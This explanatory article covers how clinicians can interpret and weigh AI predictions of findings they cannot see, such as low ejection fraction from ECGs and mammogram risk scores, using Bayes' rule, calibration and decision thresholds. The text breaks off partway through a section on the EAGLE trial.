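# How clinicians use AI predictions for findings they were not trained to detect

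## When an AI tool reports something the clinician cannot see

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now analyse many of the images and traces that clinicians read, including X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and electrocardiograms. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Many detect things that a trained reader could also find, such as a nodule in a lung. Others report things that the reader cannot find, such as a weak heart muscle from an electrocardiogram, a pancreatic tumour on a CT scan without contrast dye, or a raised risk of future breast cancer from a mammogram with no cancer on it. These outputs are unverifiable predictions, meaning that the clinician cannot confirm or refute them by inspecting the same image or trace, though another test may do so.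 She still has to decide what to do about them.

Suppose an emergency physician orders an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, for a patient with a cough and some breathlessness. The trace looks ordinary to her. A few minutes later EchoNext, a program that analyses ECGs, returns a notice of suspected structural heart disease, meaning a fault in the heart's chambers, walls or valves. The notice also includes a marker for low ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The marker means a value below 45%, according to the clearance documents from the FDA (2026); in a healthy heart the share is more than half. She checks the trace again, and it still looks ordinary. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the beating heart, would show whether the program is right, but it needs a machine and a trained operator,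 and the hospital cannot scan everyone who has an ECG.

### How a model comes to report it

The physician learned to read ECGs from other readers, and she recognises the findings they could describe. EchoNext's developers, at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University, instead gathered more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, each pair from the same patient. The pairs came from 230,000 patients over 14 years, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. They labelled each ECG using the echocardiogram report. An ECG was a positive example if the report showed an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a ventricle wall at least 1.3 cm thick, moderate or severe valve disease, or any of several other abnormalities listed in the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

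A neural network then received each ECG, together with details such as age and sex, and produced a score. The training procedure repeatedly compared these scores with the labels and adjusted the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody had to mark the relevant parts of the ECGs. Programs that detect lung nodules often learn from outlines that radiologists have drawn, so a radiologist can at least examine the same shadow and disagree with the result. EchoNext's labels came from a different test, so they were not limited by what people can read from an ECG. If weak ventricles leave a consistent electrical pattern, training can pick it up, even if it is faint and spread across the twelve leads.

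Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, date the field from 2019, when Attia and colleagues trained a model on more than 44,000 patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less from ECGs and tested it on another 52,000. The same method works when ECGs are paired with other data. Another group matched 1.5 million ECGs with blood potassium levels. At Yale, Knight and colleagues matched 194,551 ECGs with written echocardiogram reports instead of a fixed list of diseases, according to ScienceNews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG*. The input can also be an ultrasound. Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, used ultrasound images to predict physical traits that human readers cannot readily see in them.

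A model trained this way reproduces the faults of the test used to label its data. EchoNext's developers counted a condition as absent when the echocardiogram report left out the measurement, but physicians who reviewed 50 charts per condition found at most one misclassified (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*). Other labels are less rigorous. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* notes that for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, some studies rely on expert-reviewed imaging, while one used diagnosis codes for part of its testing. The data also have a selection bias, because they include only patients whose doctors ordered both tests, and doctors order echocardiograms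 for people they are already worried about.

### Hidden findings, specialist findings and future events

How a clinician can check whether an AI tool's report is true depends on why she cannot see the finding herself.

Low ejection fraction on an ECG is a hidden finding, meaning one that no clinician learns to see in that kind of data. A cardiologist may suspect heart disease from an abnormal trace, which is why researchers could compare EchoNext with cardiologists in a reading test, but she has no rule for estimating ejection fraction from it. A patient's sex in a retinal photograph is a clearer example, since ophthalmologists have no use for it and never look for it. Hidden findings usually have a good confirmatory test, which shows whether the prediction was right. The medical record is enough to check a patient's sex, while ejection fraction requires an echocardiogram, whose result can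 come the same day or some weeks later, depending on the queue.

Some patients never have the test that would confirm an AI prediction. NewYork-Presbyterian's researchers ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it classified about 9% of them as at high risk of structural heart disease. Roughly half of those patients went on to have the scan, and nearly three-quarters of the scans showed the disease. For the other half, about 3,800 people, nobody learned whether the program was right.

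A specialist finding is visible in the trace, but the clinician using the tool lacks the skill to see it. The case report *PMcardio‐Assisted ECG Interpretation in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes a patient whose trace did not meet the standard criteria for the kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. PMcardio, an ECG-reading program, detected subtle signs of poor blood supply. A blood marker of heart damage was slightly raised, and the patient went straight to angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The report also cites a model for detecting blocked arteries that outperformed the standard criteria and did about as well as ECG specialists. In such cases, the clinician learns within hours whether the tool was right. An easier check in the meantime is to send the trace to a colleague who can read it, which is not possible for hidden findings.

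Predictions of future events are the hardest to check. When a program puts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer at 3%, no test that day can show that the figure is right. An MRI scan can find a cancer that is already there, but a clear scan does not disprove the forecast. Whether or not she develops cancer within five years, her outcome alone cannot prove the forecast wrong. Only the records of many women with similar scores can do that. Some forecasts are a little easier to test. Attia and colleagues also trained a model to identify patients prone to atrial fibrillation, an intermittent irregular rhythm, from ECGs recorded while the rhythm was normal. A wearable monitor may catch an episode within weeks, but if it doesn't, the patient may still be prone to the condition.

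It is not always clear whether a clinician could have seen what an AI tool reported. The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026) describes a 45-year-old man who came to a NewYork-Presbyterian emergency department in February 2025 after four days of worsening breathlessness. His chest X-ray was clear, he had recently breathed wildfire smoke, and the doctors sent him home with asthma medicine. EchoNext, an AI tool running on the hospital's ECGs as part of a trial, flagged his. The team called him back a week later, and an echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 10%. He later received a heart transplant. His ECG was abnormal, although the story has circulated as proof that AI can detect what doctors cannot. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, told the newspaper that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for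 the echocardiogram. The physician Vinay Prasad went further in *AI will beat your doctor*, arguing that a breathless 45-year-old smoker with an abnormal ECG and a raised blood marker of heart injury needed a full cardiac work-up regardless of any program's output.

Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, replied in The Star's article that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning every such patient would "probably bankrupt healthcare". Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different findings. The trace was abnormal enough to justify a scan, which was a specialist finding, but the heart pumping out only a tenth of its blood was a hidden one. The case is good evidence that an alert can help a patient whose ECG was read in a hurry, but weaker evidence about what a physician should do when the trace looks normal even to a cardiologist.

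An AI tool that detects a hidden finding may also predict a future one. Shaulian and colleagues report that patients whom the 2019 model flagged, but whose ejection fraction turned out to be normal, were more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle later. Some false alarms may therefore be early warnings. This is useful to know about a group of patients, but if clinicians treat every false alarm as a possible early warning, they can never use a normal echocardiogram as evidence that the tool was wrong.

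### What checking means when there is nothing to see

The usual safeguard for medical AI is a human who checks the output, and some legal rules require one. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that this person's job is to evaluate each AI decision and catch the rare wrong one. That is reasonable for a lung nodule, because the radiologist can look again at the spot, see that it is a blood vessel end-on, and dismiss the mark. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the harder case, in which the radiologist cannot see what the AI reports, with a question: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something".

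When a finding is hidden, a physician cannot answer Kahn's question by looking again. If ECGs from weak and healthy hearts can look equally normal to her, a normal-looking ECG gives her almost no information about whether the patient's heart is weak, even though her reading feels like a second opinion.

The clinician cannot verify the finding in the trace herself, but she can gather evidence about whether to act on it. She can check whether the patient has a pacemaker, since EchoNext is not for patients who do. She can ask about swollen ankles and breathlessness at night, look for an earlier echocardiogram, and learn how often the program's alerts prove right in similar patients. She can also order the confirmatory test. This use fits the FDA's indications, under which EchoNext identifies patients for follow-up and clinicians should not use it to make a diagnosis or to rule out the need for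 further tests.

The change also complicates the usual way of supervising the clinicians who check AI results. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is 95% accurate, her team talks to that radiologist. This makes sense for visible findings, because the radiologist should have caught some of the five errors. But a radiologist with no information about which five results are wrong would do better to accept all 100. If she rejected five at random, she would on average reject 4.75 correct results and only 0.25 wrong ones. Clinicians rarely have so little information, because they know the patient. Still, when the finding is hidden, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show carelessness.

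### Terms for the clinician's errors and the tool's

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the clinician's own judgement or other evidence would have been right. For example, the physician might start heart-failure drugs because of the alert even though the patient had a normal echocardiogram last week. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting the AI when it is right, as when the ventricle is weak but the physician ignores the alert because the trace looks fine. An override is any decision that goes against the output, so ignoring the alert is an override whether or not the ventricle is weak. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance.

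By these definitions, a physician who orders an echocardiogram after a false alarm has not necessarily over-relied on the tool. If no other evidence suggested that the heart was healthy, she did not give up a better judgement to follow the alarm, and the unneeded scan is a drawback of using the tool.

Describing EchoNext's accuracy takes several measures. The FDA's summary covers 102,219 patients from four health systems, 34.8% of whom had structural heart disease. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom EchoNext flags, was 73.7%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, was 75.2%. Among 1,000 such patients, 348 would have the disease, and EchoNext would flag about 256 of them and miss 92. Of the 652 without it, EchoNext would clear about 490 and flag 162. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which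 is 256 out of 418, or about 61%.

Positive predictive value depends on the patients as well as the software, because it falls as the disease becomes rarer. For leaking valves, the FDA's summary reports a value of 42.2% where 16.4% of patients have the condition, and an estimated 16.0% where only 5% do. At that lower prevalence, about five in six alerts from the same software are false.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The 2019 model reached 0.93, which means that it would score a patient with a weak ventricle above a patient without one in about 93 of 100 random pairs.

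A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, the probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in five patients given a 20% risk has the disease. Otabor and colleagues tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released relative of the commercial program, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, the AUC was a respectable 0.78, but the average predicted risk was 40% when only 5% of the patients had the condition. A simple correction, based on how common each condition had been in the training data, removed most of the error. The cleared EchoNext gives a yes-or-no notice, so its users would not see such inaccurate percentages, but they also cannot tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

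### Tools already in clinics

The FDA cleared EchoNext in June 2026. News reports and the hospital's headline call this an approval, which is a different and more demanding process. Clearance means the agency found the program substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, here one that flags hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from ECGs. Every patient in the supporting study had had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG because a doctor had ordered one, which helps explain why more than a third of them had heart disease. The clearance summary describes a usability test with 15 participants and no use errors, but no test of whether clinicians respond well to the alerts.

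EchoNext has quickly become available to clinicians, who can use it free of charge through OpenEvidence, an AI platform for medical questions. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), an investor in Elias's company, reports that 650,000 US physicians use the platform. OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, Travis Zack, told TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* that tools of this kind should not stay confined to academic medical centres. That is a fair argument, but wider access also changes the setting in which the tool is used. In the transplant case, a research team received the alert and called the patient back. A physician who submits an ECG to OpenEvidence gets the prediction herself and has to arrange any follow-up, perhaps in an office where heart disease is much rarer than it was among the FDA's 102,219 patients.

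EchoNext has competitors. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, reports that Bunkerhill Health sells a cleared program that detects an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 for each assessment with such tools.

Forecasts from mammograms have also entered care. In May 2025 the company Clairity announced that the FDA had authorised Clairity Breast, the first tool to predict five-year breast cancer risk from a screening mammogram alone (Applied Radiology, *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2025). The FDA used its "de novo" route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. According to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, the software analyses the mammogram separately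 and produces a percentage that the patient can receive, and the radiologist does not use this score when reading the mammogram. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the first score to a clinical patient in February 2026, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), and women can ask for one at a routine screening appointment there.

Two months later the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines, added AI scores from mammograms to its risk assessment. Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, from the age of 35, a five-year risk of 1.7% or more counts as increased and should prompt the doctor to consider extra imaging and discuss preventive drugs and lifestyle. If the score is well calibrated, about 17 of every 1,000 women exactly at that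 threshold will develop breast cancer within five years, but neither the doctor nor the radiologist can tell at the appointment which women they will be.

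## How much weight an unverifiable prediction deserves

The physician with an ordinary-looking ECG and a notice of suspected heart disease has two things to combine: what she thought about the patient before the notice arrived, and how far the notice should shift that view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, combines them. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then one multiplication:

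posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of disease before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio compares how often the result occurs in patients with and without the disease. It is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) for a positive result, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity for a negative one. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence of disease and one between 2 and 5 is weak evidence.

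By that rule, current AI-ECGs for low ejection fraction give weak evidence. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five tests on 101,875 outside patients and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. The likelihood ratio of an alert is therefore 0.86/0.21, or about 4.

If a patient has swollen ankles and wakes breathless at night, a physician might put the chance of a weak ventricle at 20% before the alert. The alert raises the odds about fourfold, from 0.25 to about 1, so the probability becomes about 50%. For a fit person having an ECG before a knee operation, with a prior probability of 1%, the same alert raises the probability to about 4%. The physician cannot see the finding in either trace, so her main contribution is the prior probability she estimates from what she knows about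 each patient.

People often ignore how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe a textbook case in which 1% of women have breast cancer and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians estimating that figure sometimes give the 80% sensitivity instead.

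### Counting the same evidence twice

The multiplication works only if the likelihood ratio holds among patients who share the features the physician has already used to set her prior. Suppose she raises her prior because the patient is 80. EchoNext-Mini takes age as an input, along with sex, heart rate and several intervals measured from the ECG, so the patient's age may already have raised the score. If it has, she counts age twice when she multiplies her age-adjusted prior by the tool's overall likelihood ratio.

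In an extreme case, a program might flag every patient over 70 and nobody else. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients over 70, of whom 100 have the disease, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 20 do. The program flags 100 of the 120 diseased patients and 900 of the 1,880 healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.83/0.48, or about 1.7. A physician who starts from 10% for an older patient and applies that ratio mistakenly raises her estimate to 16%. The correct estimate is still 10%, because the flag depends only on age, which she had already taken into account.

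Real models do better than that, but they may show some of the same effect. When Otabor and colleagues tested EchoNext-Mini in Boston, the AUC for structural heart disease was 0.790 over all patients. It was lower within each age band: 0.773 below 65, 0.751 from 65 to 79, and 0.732 from 80 upwards. One would expect this if the overall AUC comes partly from ranking older patients above younger ones, which a physician can do without software. Otabor and colleagues think differences in case mix explain the decline with age, and both explanations could be true.

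Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, turned these mistakes into a model that they could fit to radiologists' answers. In simplified form:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI result + d × log odds from the reader's own information

A perfect Bayesian has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what she already knows. A reader with b smaller than d gives the AI too little weight relative to her own information. A reader who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, when both come from the same X-ray, is double counting, which the economists call signal dependence neglect. They prove that a reader whose only mistake is underweighting the AI still gains from seeing it, but one who double counts can make worse decisions than she would alone. The radiologists in their experiment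 made both mistakes.

In that experiment, the overlap came mostly from the image, which the reader and the program both interpreted. When the finding is hidden, there is less overlap of this kind because the physician gets little from the trace. The remaining overlap comes from age, sex and any visible feature of the ECG that raised her suspicion. She can safely add information the model never had, such as symptoms, a blood test or last year's echocardiogram.

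### A Russian test of the 2019 model

The weight a prediction deserves depends heavily on the prior, meaning how common the finding is among the people tested. In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran the Mayo Clinic's 2019 model for low ejection fraction on ECGs from 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69 in Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk. The adults came from a random sample of the population, and all of them had an echocardiogram regardless of what their ECG looked like. Only 26 of them (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, compared with 7.8% of the Mayo patients in the original study.

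At the original cut-off, the model flagged 118 people, including seven of the 26 who had a weak ventricle. Sensitivity was therefore 26.9%, and specificity was 97.4%. The likelihood ratio was 0.269/0.026, or about 10, which counts as strong evidence. But the prior odds were only about 0.006, so the posterior odds were about 0.06 and the positive predictive value was about 6%. At the original cohort's prevalence of 7.8%, the prior odds would be 0.085. The same likelihood ratio would then give posterior odds of 0.87 and a positive predictive value of about 47%.

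A physician cannot tell from ECG traces how often a program's predictions are wrong. If a program for lung nodules were wrong in 16 of every 17 marks, a radiologist would notice within days. A physician in Novosibirsk whose ECG program had the same error rate would see 17 flagged ECGs that all looked ordinary. She would learn the error rate only by ordering 17 echocardiograms and keeping count.

The likelihood ratio changed along with the prior, but the calculation that leads to 47% changes only the prior, as textbook examples do. In the Mayo Clinic's own test, the same cut-off had given a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%, for a likelihood ratio of 6 and a positive predictive value of about 34%. The table applies the three sets of figures to both prevalences.

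| Where the figures come from | Likelihood ratio, alert | Likelihood ratio, no alert | Chance of disease after an alert, 0.6% prevalence | Same, 7.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic patients | 6.0 | 0.16 | 3.5% | 34% |
| Russian population sample | 10 | 0.75 | 6% | 47% |
| Five pooled outside tests | 4.1 | 0.18 | 2.4% | 26% |

When the model gave no alert at the Mayo Clinic, the odds that a patient had a weak ventricle fell to about a sixth of what they had been. In Russia they fell only to three quarters, because the model missed 19 of the 26 cases. A physician there would have had little reason to be reassured by the lack of an alert.

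Attia and colleagues could not say why performance dropped, but they mention different ECG equipment, differences in how the echocardiograms measured ejection fraction, and a healthier population as possible reasons. The Russian figures are also based on 26 patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 11.6% to 47.8%, so the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 18.

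### Why calibration has to be local

The Mayo model produces a score between 0 and 1. The cut-off was 0.256, which Attia and colleagues describe as a probability of at least 25.6%. In Russia, 5.9% of the people who scored above the cut-off had the disease, so the score was badly calibrated there, although the model ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82.

If two places differ only in how common the disease is, arithmetic can correct the score. The
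correction converts the score to odds, divides by the prior odds of disease where the model was trained, and multiplies by the prior odds where it is used. A Mayo score of 0.256 then becomes about 2.4% in the Russian sample. This requires knowing the local prevalence and checking afterwards that nothing else has changed.

EchoNext-Mini needed a similar repair for a different reason. Otabor and colleagues ran it on the Boston patients and on the developers' test set. Its probability for structural heart disease as a whole was close to right in both groups. In Boston it averaged 44%, and 47% of the patients had the disease. Its probabilities for all 11 individual conditions were too high in both groups, so the problem was not specific to Boston's patients. In Boston, the average probabilities for these conditions ranged from 28% to 42%, while their true frequencies ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%.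 For each condition, giving every patient that condition's average rate would have produced smaller errors than the model's probabilities.

These outputs resemble those of a model that assumes even odds of every condition for every patient. With prior odds of 1, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the output odds still need to be multiplied by the actual prior odds. Otabor and colleagues did this with a correction made from the training data, which turns an output of 40% for aortic stenosis into about 3%. The correction requires no local echocardiograms, which helps hospitals that cannot assemble any.

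After the correction, the probabilities for low ejection fraction in Boston were still too high, averaging nearly 22% when 16% of patients had the condition. Refitting the scores to Boston's own echocardiograms fixed this, but a hospital without such data would not have known that its probabilities were too high. Because every patient in the study had been sent for an echocardiogram, even the refitted scores are calibrated only for patients whom doctors refer for one. A hospital that runs the tool on everyone who has an ECG needs data from patients whose doctors saw no reason to refer them.

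A tool with the wrong prior may also give its users a wrong sense of how common a condition is. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide from symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from a tool trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to follow the tool when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. It also reinforced their tendency to forget that dengue is rare. The experiment was small and the participants were lay people. Clinicians know that dengue is rare in most places, but they may have no firm idea how many of their patients have an undiagnosed weak ventricle.

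### What overrides do to accuracy

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right with probability a. A clinician overrides a fraction p of them, for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. She keeps a(1 − p) of the correct answers and turns (1 − a)p wrong ones into right ones, so:

accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

If a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right and a clinician overrides 20 at random, the overrides will on average spoil 16 right answers and repair 4 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. In general, accuracy after random overrides is a − p(2a − 1), where a is the tool's accuracy and p is the share of answers overridden. Random overrides therefore do harm whenever the tool is right more than half the time, and they do more harm the better the tool is. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same override rate lowers accuracy to 77%.

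When the finding is hidden, overriding an alert because the trace looks normal comes close to overriding at random.

Overriding a tool raises a clinician's accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. If the tool is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. The prior odds that the 80% tool is wrong are 1 to 4, so by Bayes' rule, whatever prompts her to override it needs a likelihood ratio above 4.

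Clinicians sometimes have information strong enough to justify overriding an alert, even if they can't check how the model produced it. A normal echocardiogram from last week, for example, is far more common when an alert is false than when it is true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails on snowy landscapes. An experienced photographer overrides it when she sees snow, without checking how the camera calculated the exposure.

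Conditions that make an AI prediction less reliable may be visible on an ECG even when the predicted finding is not. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes work by Yagi and colleagues, who trained four models to detect weak ventricles, using data from different regions. All four detected fewer cases in patients with atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker rhythm or left bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's electrical conduction). Any physician can recognise these conditions on the trace. Clinicians therefore have reason to take little comfort from a negative result in such a patient, though rarely enough reason to reverse it.

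The tool's confidence score can help as well. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) imagine two models that are wrong equally often, one of which is less confident when it is wrong. Only that model's score helps a clinician choose which cases to re-examine. EchoNext's yes-or-no notice leaves out the score, and experiments are needed to test whether clinicians use it well when they have it.

Accuracy is a poor goal for rare diseases, however. In the Russian sample, the model classified 97.0% of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would have classified 99.4% correctly. A physician there who cared only about accuracy should have dismissed all 118 alerts, since 111 were false, and seven people with weak hearts would have gone undiagnosed. Physicians don't consider a needless scan as bad as a missed weak heart, but the override formula weighs them equally.

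### When a scan is worth ordering

In the decision-theory model of Agarwal and colleagues, a clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a weak ventricle is 20 times as bad as ordering a needless echocardiogram, the threshold is odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. An alert that leaves a 6% chance of disease would then justify the scan, even though the alert is almost certainly false, but one that leaves a 2.4% chance would not.

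*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an echocardiogram at $1,801. At that price, scanning the 118 people flagged in Russia would cost about $30,000 for each weak ventricle found. If the predictive value were 34%, as it was in the Mayo patients, each one found would cost about $5,300.

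Attia and colleagues also tried a much lower cut-off in the Russian data, 0.0163, which caught 22 of the 26 cases but flagged 1,543 people. Finding the 15 extra cases would take 1,425 extra scans, at about $171,000 per extra case. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides how much finding a case is worth, usually on behalf of physicians who never see the calculation.

Thao and colleagues estimated the Mayo model's cost-effectiveness with a simulation based on EAGLE, a randomised trial of the model in US practice. Using the model cost $27,858 for each additional year of life in full health, well under the $100,000 they considered acceptable. In outpatients, the figure was $1,651. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much early treatment delays heart failure and about patients who were never scanned.

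Following up a prediction takes time as well as money. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, who must then spend time resolving the contradiction. They argue that a tool should withhold advice that is unlikely to be worth that effort. For a hidden finding, resolving the contradiction usually means another test, so their argument supports a higher cut-off where the disease is rare.

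The threshold also depends on what the physician would have done without the tool. Otabor and colleagues follow EchoNext's developers in distinguishing two uses. The tool can be a safety net, prompting a scan for someone who would not otherwise have had one, or a gatekeeper, helping the physician decide whether to scan a patient already suspected of disease. In the second use, the absence of an alert matters most. With the pooled likelihood ratio of 0.18, a patient with a 20% prior and no alert still has about a 4% chance of a weak ventricle. That is low enough to cancel the scan if the physician's threshold for scanning is 5%, but not if it is 3%.

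A third use is to decide whom to scan first when scans are scarce. If the Boston hospital could have scanned only 10% of the patients, scanning those with the highest EchoNext-Mini scores would have found 19% of those with structural heart disease, compared with 10% if patients were chosen at random. Doctors do not choose patients at random, so the real gain would be smaller. Otabor and colleagues also found that using the model was better than scanning everyone only for physicians whose threshold was above roughly 10%, which makes sense in a group where almost half had the disease.

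Treatment needs a higher threshold than testing, because a drug can harm a healthy person more than an ultrasound can. Haverkamp and colleagues calculated the chance that a positive result is correct for the model that predicts atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm, which has a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. Among 50-year-olds, about 0.5% of whom have the condition, the chance is 1.9%. In the study population, where 8.4% have it, the chance is 26%. They recommend longer heart monitoring after an alert. Guidelines require an ECG recording of atrial fibrillation itself before a patient is given blood thinners for it, so a prediction from a normal trace is not enough.

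### Measuring appropriate reliance

A prior, a likelihood ratio and a threshold together determine what a clinician should do. Experimental researchers usually apply a simpler standard. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Von Felten and colleagues measure reliance on AI with two ratios devised by Schemmer and colleagues. Each participant answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switched to the AI's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, among those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start are excluded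 because nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

These measures work badly for hidden findings. In the Russian sample, if a physician's first answer is always "looks normal", the tool contradicts her 118 times and is right in seven. If she follows every alert, she scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and if she ignores every alert, the scores swap. The measures don't show which policy is better, because that depends on the threshold. They also leave out the 19 people whose finding both she and the tool missed.

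Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome. Two loan applicants with identical files get identical predictions, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although no one could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the clinician follows the AI when she should expect it to do better than she would. Under this standard, a physician who orders a scan after a false alarm did nothing wrong if the alert had put the patient above her threshold for scanning. But the standard requires an estimate of whether the AI will do better than the clinician, and nobody has a good one for a tool without local calibration.

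Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a more formal version in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They compare her results with those of an ideal Bayesian who has the same information, and divide her shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

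The override example shows why it is useful to separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. A clinician who randomly overrides 20% of the answers from an 80% accurate tool scores 68%. If no available information distinguishes the tool's errors from its correct answers, the ideal user never overrides it and scores 80%. The 12 points the clinician lost are then all reliance loss, and she should override less often. If the available information identifies every error, the ideal user overrides the 20% of answers that are wrong and scores 100%. The clinician's override rate is then correct, and the 32 points she lost are all discrimination loss, so she needs to learn which answers to override.

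Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, on law-school admission questions, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone. A physician who has only the trace is in much the same position as the people reading hotel reviews. The framework expresses each loss as a fraction of what an ideal combination could gain, and here that gain is close to zero, so there is little to measure. The framework also assumes that the person can make her own prediction for every case, but a physician can predict a hidden finding only from the rest of the patient's record.

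### When the truth comes late, or only for some patients

All of these measures except Fok and Weld's strategy grading require knowing whether the AI was right in each case. To judge this for chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities that five experienced radiologists gave for each patient, partly because many chest conditions have no definitive test and partly because doctors order follow-up tests only when they suspect disease. A panel of readers cannot establish whether a finding is present if none of them can see it. That requires a confirmatory test, and even its result can be uncertain. In the Russian study, two standard ways of calculating ejection fraction from the same echocardiograms agreed poorly, and Attia and colleagues had to choose one.

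A harder problem is that only some patients have the test. In the EAGLE trial group whose clinicians received the AI results, the model flagged 692 patients. Clinicians ordered echocardiograms for 343 of them, and 78 had a low ejection fraction. Of the 10,881 unflagged patients, 1,879 had the scan for other reasons, and 24 had a low ejection fraction. Among scanned patients, the model flagged 78 of 102 cases, a sensitivity of 76%.

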